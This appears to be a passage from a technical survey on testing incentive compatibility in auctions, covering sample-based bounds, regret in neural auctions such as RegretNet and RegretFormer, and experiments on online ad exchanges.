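The seller should test the mechanism on samples that she did not use to design it. If she charges a fee of $2-\hat p$ and tests it on the data that gave her $\hat p$, she will measure a gain of exactly 0, because the auction is BIC under the empirical distribution whatever the true $p$ is.

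A test on fresh data can also give a tighter limit than a theorem about the learning procedure, because the test covers one mechanism instead of every mechanism the procedure might have produced. For two bidders, two items and a grid step of 0.1, Gonczarowski and Weinberg's theorem allowed 0.4 for estimation error after 428,000 samples. That auction has 29,040 combinations of a rounded type and a possible lie. If payments are between zero and the reported value, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give 95 per cent confidence, with 100,000 fresh samples, that no true gain from lying exceeds its measured value by more than 0.05. This limit does not include the error from rounding live bids.

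### Gains between grid points

Testing only a grid of reports can miss a large gain from lying, because utility jumps when a report passes a rival's. In a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a bidder with value 1 earns nothing by reporting honestly. A report of $r$ earns $1-r$ whenever it beats the rival. Suppose the sampled rival values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best lies are just above 0.4 and just above 0.6, and each gains nearly 0.3 on average. On the grid 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, the best lie is 0.5, which gains 0.25.

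Now suppose that all four sampled values lie between 0.775 and 0.85. A bidder who reports just above 0.85 beats all four and gains almost 0.15. But on the grid, a bidder who reports 0.75 loses to all four, and one who reports 1 pays the item's full value, so the estimated gain from lying is 0.

The second estimate fails because the jumps cluster between two grid points. Balcan and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *dispersion*. The $N$ utility functions, one for each sampled profile, are $(w,k)$-dispersed if no ball of radius $w$ contains jumps of more than $k$ of them. Suppose that between jumps, utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of type or report. Moving a report by up to $w$ then changes most of the utilities by at most $Lw$. At most $k$ of them can change by more, and those by at most 2, since utilities lie between −1 and 1. The average therefore changes by at most

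$$Lw+\frac{2k}{N}.$$

Moving a true type and a report to their nearest grid points takes four such steps, two for the payoff from lying and two for the payoff from honesty. Checking only grid points therefore underestimates the largest gain from lying by at most $4Lw+8k/N$.

In a first-price auction, a bidder's utility jumps only where the report crosses the highest rival value. The position of the jump does not depend on the bidder's true type, so the same count of jumps applies to every type. If values have a density of at most $\kappa$, large clusters of jumps are unlikely. For $w$ of order $1/(\kappa\sqrt N)$, $k$ is then of order $n\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. The seller can also count the jumps in her own sample.

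### The error from sampling

A fine grid finds the best lie against the sampled rivals, but the sample may misrepresent the true rivals. The seller does not know in advance which pair of type and report will give the maximum, so she needs accurate averages for all pairs at once. Pseudo-dimension measures how hard it is to get them. It is the largest number $d$ of rival profiles that can each be assigned a threshold such that, for every subset of the profiles, some pair of type and report gives utility at or below the threshold on exactly that subset.

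For a first-price auction of one item, $d=2$. The bidder earns $t-r$ against every profile that the report beats and 0 against the rest, so two numbers determine the whole pattern. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the true gain exceeds the estimate by at most

$$4Lw+\frac{8k}{N}+2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}.$$

The table gives Balcan and colleagues' rates for several auctions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the error. A generalised second-price auction sells advertising slots in order of weighted bids, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept their slot. In a uniform-price auction, $m$ identical units all sell at the same market-clearing price.

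| Auction | Error of the estimate | Order of the pseudo-dimension |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, one item | $(1/\kappa+n)/\sqrt N$ | 2 (exact) |
| Generalised second-price | $(1/\kappa+n^{3/2})/\sqrt N$ | $n\ln n$ |
| Uniform-price, $m$ units | $(1/\kappa+nm^2)/\sqrt N$ | $m\ln(nm)$ |
| First-price, bids on bundles of $\ell$ items | $(1/\kappa+(n+1)^{2\ell}\sqrt\ell)/\sqrt N$ | $\ell\,2^\ell\ln n$ |

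The first three bounds are practical, but the last is not. With two bidders and five items, it would require on the order of $10^{12}$ samples for an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. The term $1/\kappa$ comes from the grid step. Concentrated values have a high $\kappa$ and need a finer grid, which increases computing time but does not reduce accuracy.

The constants for dispersion are not explicit, but in a simple case one can count the jumps directly. Take a first-price auction with two bidders, values uniform between 0 and 1, and 100,000 samples. With $w=0.0001$, about 20 sampled values fall in a typical interval of width $2w$, and no such interval is likely to contain more than 50. The two grid terms add up to about 0.004. For $\delta=0.025$, the pseudo-dimension term is 0.043 and the last term is 0.010, both with the usual constants for payoffs with a range of 1. That range suits this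 auction because nobody gains by overbidding. The total is about 0.058. The true gain is 0.25, for a bidder with value 1 who reports 0.5.

A direct argument gives a tighter bound. The gain from a lie is $(t-r)\,G(r)$, where $G(r)$ is the chance that the highest rival value is below $r$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the error in an estimate of $G$ at all points at once, and with the same data and 95 per cent confidence, that bound is about 0.005.

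The larger obstacle is computing time. A grid with 100 values per item has $10^8$ type-report pairs for two items and $10^{40}$ for ten. Balcan and colleagues also give a greedy method that keeps adding pairs whose gains across the sample differ from those of the pairs already chosen. For a fixed $d$, the number of pairs it needs is polynomial in $N$, but finding the next pair can be hard.

### The largest average gain and the average largest gain

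Designers of neural auctions usually measure a different quantity. RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps *expected ex-post regret* low:

$$R_i=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D}\Big[\max_r\big(u_i(t_i;\,r,t_{-i})-u_i(t_i;\,t_i,t_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

A bidder who picks the lie after seeing the rivals' reports can gain more, but averaging over the bidder's own type can lower the gain, so either quantity can be larger.

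Two auctions with values of 1 and 2 show both cases. The first is the auction with a fee, with $p=0.5$ and the fee set correctly at 1.5. A high type is indifferent on average but would save 0.5 by reporting 1 against another high type. Two high types meet one time in four, so regret is 0.125. In the second auction, the higher report wins, a coin toss breaks ties, and the winner pays their own report. Only 1 per cent of bidders are high types. A high type earns nothing by reporting honestly and almost 0.5 by reporting 1, but high types are too rare to affect the average much.

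| Auction | Largest misreport gain | Expected ex-post regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fee of 1.5, $p=0.5$ | 0 | 0.125 |
| Winner pays own report, $p=0.01$ | 0.495 | 0.005 |

Low regret limits the misreport gain of common types. A bidder gains no more from one lie used against all possible rival types than from the best lie against each, so a type of bidder $i$ with probability $q$ has a misreport gain of at most $R_i/q$. If every type of every bidder has probability at least $q$ and no bidder's regret exceeds $R$, the mechanism is $(R/q)$-BIC. The second auction attains this bound exactly. With continuous types no such $q$ exists, so only the weaker bound from Markov's inequality remains, which leaves out a share of types. A small misreport gain does not limit regret, because even an exactly BIC auction can have high regret.

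Equally likely types help because, with $T$ of them, each type can gain at most $TR$ by misreporting. Wang and colleagues note that the transformation by Conitzer and colleagues can make RegretNet exactly BIC when types are uniform and independent.

### How neural auctions learn low regret

*Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) describes RegretNet as having two networks. The first uses the bids to compute each bidder's chance of getting each item, with a dummy bidder representing the item going unsold. The second sets each bidder's payment as a share, between 0 and 1, of the reported value of their items, so honest bidders never expect to overpay.

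Training alternates between searching for profitable lies and adjusting the networks. For each sampled profile, the search starts from some report and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the bidder's utility. The algorithm then adjusts the networks to raise revenue and reduce the gains from those lies. This method, known as an augmented Lagrangian, raises the penalty on regret for as long as regret remains. Sun and colleagues note that the search takes a lot of computation because it runs many additional auctions, and that mechanisms that are DSIC by construction don't need it.

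Dütting and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound, which limits how far expected regret on new bidders can exceed average regret on the training sample. The limit shrinks as the sample grows. Balcan and colleagues describe this guarantee as complementary to their own, because it concerns the expected value of a bidder's maximum gain from lying, while theirs concerns the maximum expected gain.

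When types are single numbers, a designer can sometimes replace the estimate with a proof. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* trains a single-item version of RegretNet to a regret of at most 0.0001, discards the payment network, and uses integer programming to check the allocation network. Every allocation rule in its reported results passed, so each one is exactly DSIC with suitable payments.

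With several items there is no such simple check, so designers rely on test samples, which can miss rare but large gains from lying. If a bidder could gain 1 unit by lying in an average of three auctions per 10,000, average regret would rise by 0.0003, but a test on 10,000 auctions would miss all such cases about 5 per cent of the time. Recent regret figures for small auctions are also around 0.0003.

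### When the search misses the best lie

Every such figure also depends on how thoroughly the evaluation searches for profitable lies. Finding one proves that regret is at least as large as the gain from that lie, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that designers of different networks put very different amounts of effort into this search. RegretNet's evaluation starts from 1,000 random lies and improves each over 2,000 steps, while the evaluation of RegretFormer, a later network, improves a single lie over 1,000 steps.

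You et al. first look for the best lie about each item separately, testing 1,000 possible values while keeping the other reports truthful. They then combine these lies and use them as starting points for the usual search, adding some random variations for RegretFormer. In small auctions, they could compare the result with an exhaustive search. With two bidders and two items, their method found a regret of 0.00071 for the network ALGnet in a minute and a half, while the exhaustive search found 0.00072 in 25.5 hours.

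Their re-measured figures, for additive values uniform between 0 and 1, are as follows:

| Bidders × items | Network | Original regret | Re-measured regret | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | RegretNet | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 0.878 |
| 2 × 2 | ALGnet | 0.00071 | 0.00072 | 0.880 |
| 2 × 2 | RegretFormer | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 0.902 |
| 3 × 10 | RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 5.54 |
| 3 × 10 | ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 5.55 |
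| 3 × 10 | RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's re-measured regret with three bidders and ten items is about 71 times the original figure. Its higher revenue is therefore poor evidence of a better auction, because the calculation assumes that bidders pass up large gains from lying. With two bidders and two items, its revenue of 0.902 also exceeds the limit of 0.892 that Jiang and colleagues proved for DSIC auctions. A version trained more strictly, with an original regret of 0.00004, still had a re-measured regret of 0.018.

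The original figure for ALGnet with ten items was too low. Lying about just one item gained 0.00217 on average, more than the 0.00156 that the original search had found over all lies. The re-measured figures could also be too low, because the better search that produced them was not exhaustive. With ten items and 1,000 possible values for each, an exhaustive search would have to try $10^{30}$ reports per bidder in every sampled auction.

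*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) alters features inside a trained network to see how allocations, payments and incentives change.

A designer who wanted BIC itself would have to search for one lie per type that does well on average against many rivals. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) comes close to this. It trains a mechanism to raise the total reward of agents who act over many steps, with a penalty for violations of incentive compatibility. Neural networks represent the ways an agent might deviate. Fully retraining these networks after each change to the mechanism would be impractical, because it would take a complete run of reinforcement learning each time.

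### Testing auctions in use

Schrijvers (2021) notes in *Challenges in Online Ad Marketplaces* that the auction code on online advertising platforms has grown too large to verify by hand. Advertisers cannot see the code, but they can bid differently in similar auctions and compare the results.

Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, measure how much an advertiser with a known value can gain by misreporting it. In each round, the advertiser randomly divides many auctions into blocks, bids the true value in one block and a different amount in each of the others, and records how often each bid wins and the resulting payments. An algorithm then chooses the next bids, favouring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Like ε-BIC, this method averages the gain over rivals' bids. In simulated generalised second-price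 auctions, it did better than choosing bids at random.

An advertiser may also want to know whether an exchange uses her bids to set her future minimum prices, which can make honest bids costly even in a second-price auction. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) shows that obvious experiments can mislead, such as raising all bids by a fixed amount to see whether minimum prices rise. Suppose an advertiser bids 2 in 55 per cent of auctions and 1 in the rest. An exchange that ignored other bidders would set a minimum of 2, which earns an average of $2\times0.55=1.1$ per auction, rather than 1, which earns 1. If she adds 0.5 to every bid, a minimum of 2.5 earns only 1.375, while 1.5 earns 1.5, so the exchange lowers the minimum from 2 to 1.5 even though her bids have risen. Multiplying every bid by 1.5 avoids this problem in the example, because the best minimum then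 rises to 3.

Raising a random half of the bids is another flawed experiment. If the exchange sets one minimum bid for each website, the raised and unraised bids on a site face the same minimum, so comparing them doesn't show how raising bids affects it. The advertiser has to raise all her bids on some sites and none on others, so that her groups match the ones the exchange uses.

In *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues found that, with suitable experiments on real display-auction data, a buyer can measure both her immediate incentive to lie and the effect of her bids on future prices, even if she sees only what she pays. They report that she can detect whether her bids affect future prices at a reasonable cost. The test loses power when the exchange has other business reasons to constrain its minimum prices.

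Platforms can run similar tests in simulation. *On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) multiplies one advertiser's bid by ten factors between 0.2 and 2 and checks that a higher bid never removes the ad from the auction's second stage. This tests a condition for truthfulness but does not measure how much an advertiser could gain by lying.

### Why a measurement cannot certify zero

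No finite sample can reliably certify that the misreport gain is zero when a constraint binds. For example, the two-bidder auction with a fixed fee of 1.5 is BIC if and only if $p\le0.5$. Suppose an auditor wants a test that wrongly certifies the auction as BIC at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever $p$ is. For a fixed number of samples, the probability that the test certifies the auction changes continuously with $p$. This probability is at most 5 per cent for every $p$ above 0.5, so the same bound holds at $p=0.5$. The auction is BIC at that point, but the test fails to certify it at least 95 per cent of the time, however many samples it uses.

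With 100,000 fresh values and $p=0.5$, the auditor can still typically conclude that no type gains more than about 0.004 by lying. If the seller lowered the fee to 1.49, high types would prefer honesty by 0.01, and the same data would almost always be enough to certify exact BIC.

A positive estimate does not prove that a bidder can gain by lying. In Yao's optimal BIC auction, a bidder with values (2, 2) gains nothing by lying if rivals are equally likely to value either item at 2, but the shares of sampled rivals who value each item at 2 rarely match exactly. With 10,000 sampled rivals, the measured gain averages about 0.0014.

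Testing for DSIC is also difficult. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) considers an auditor who can enter any bids and see the outcome. With 30 bidders and two possible bids each, finding a single violation can take on the order of $2^{30}$ queries, or about a billion. With $n$ bidders, about $n/\varepsilon$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to detect a mechanism that is far from DSIC, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of bid combinations whose outcomes would have to change to make it DSIC. For 30 bidders and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 3,000. A mechanism that passes may still reward lies in up to 1 per cent of the combinations, and under the true prior these could be the ones that occur most often.
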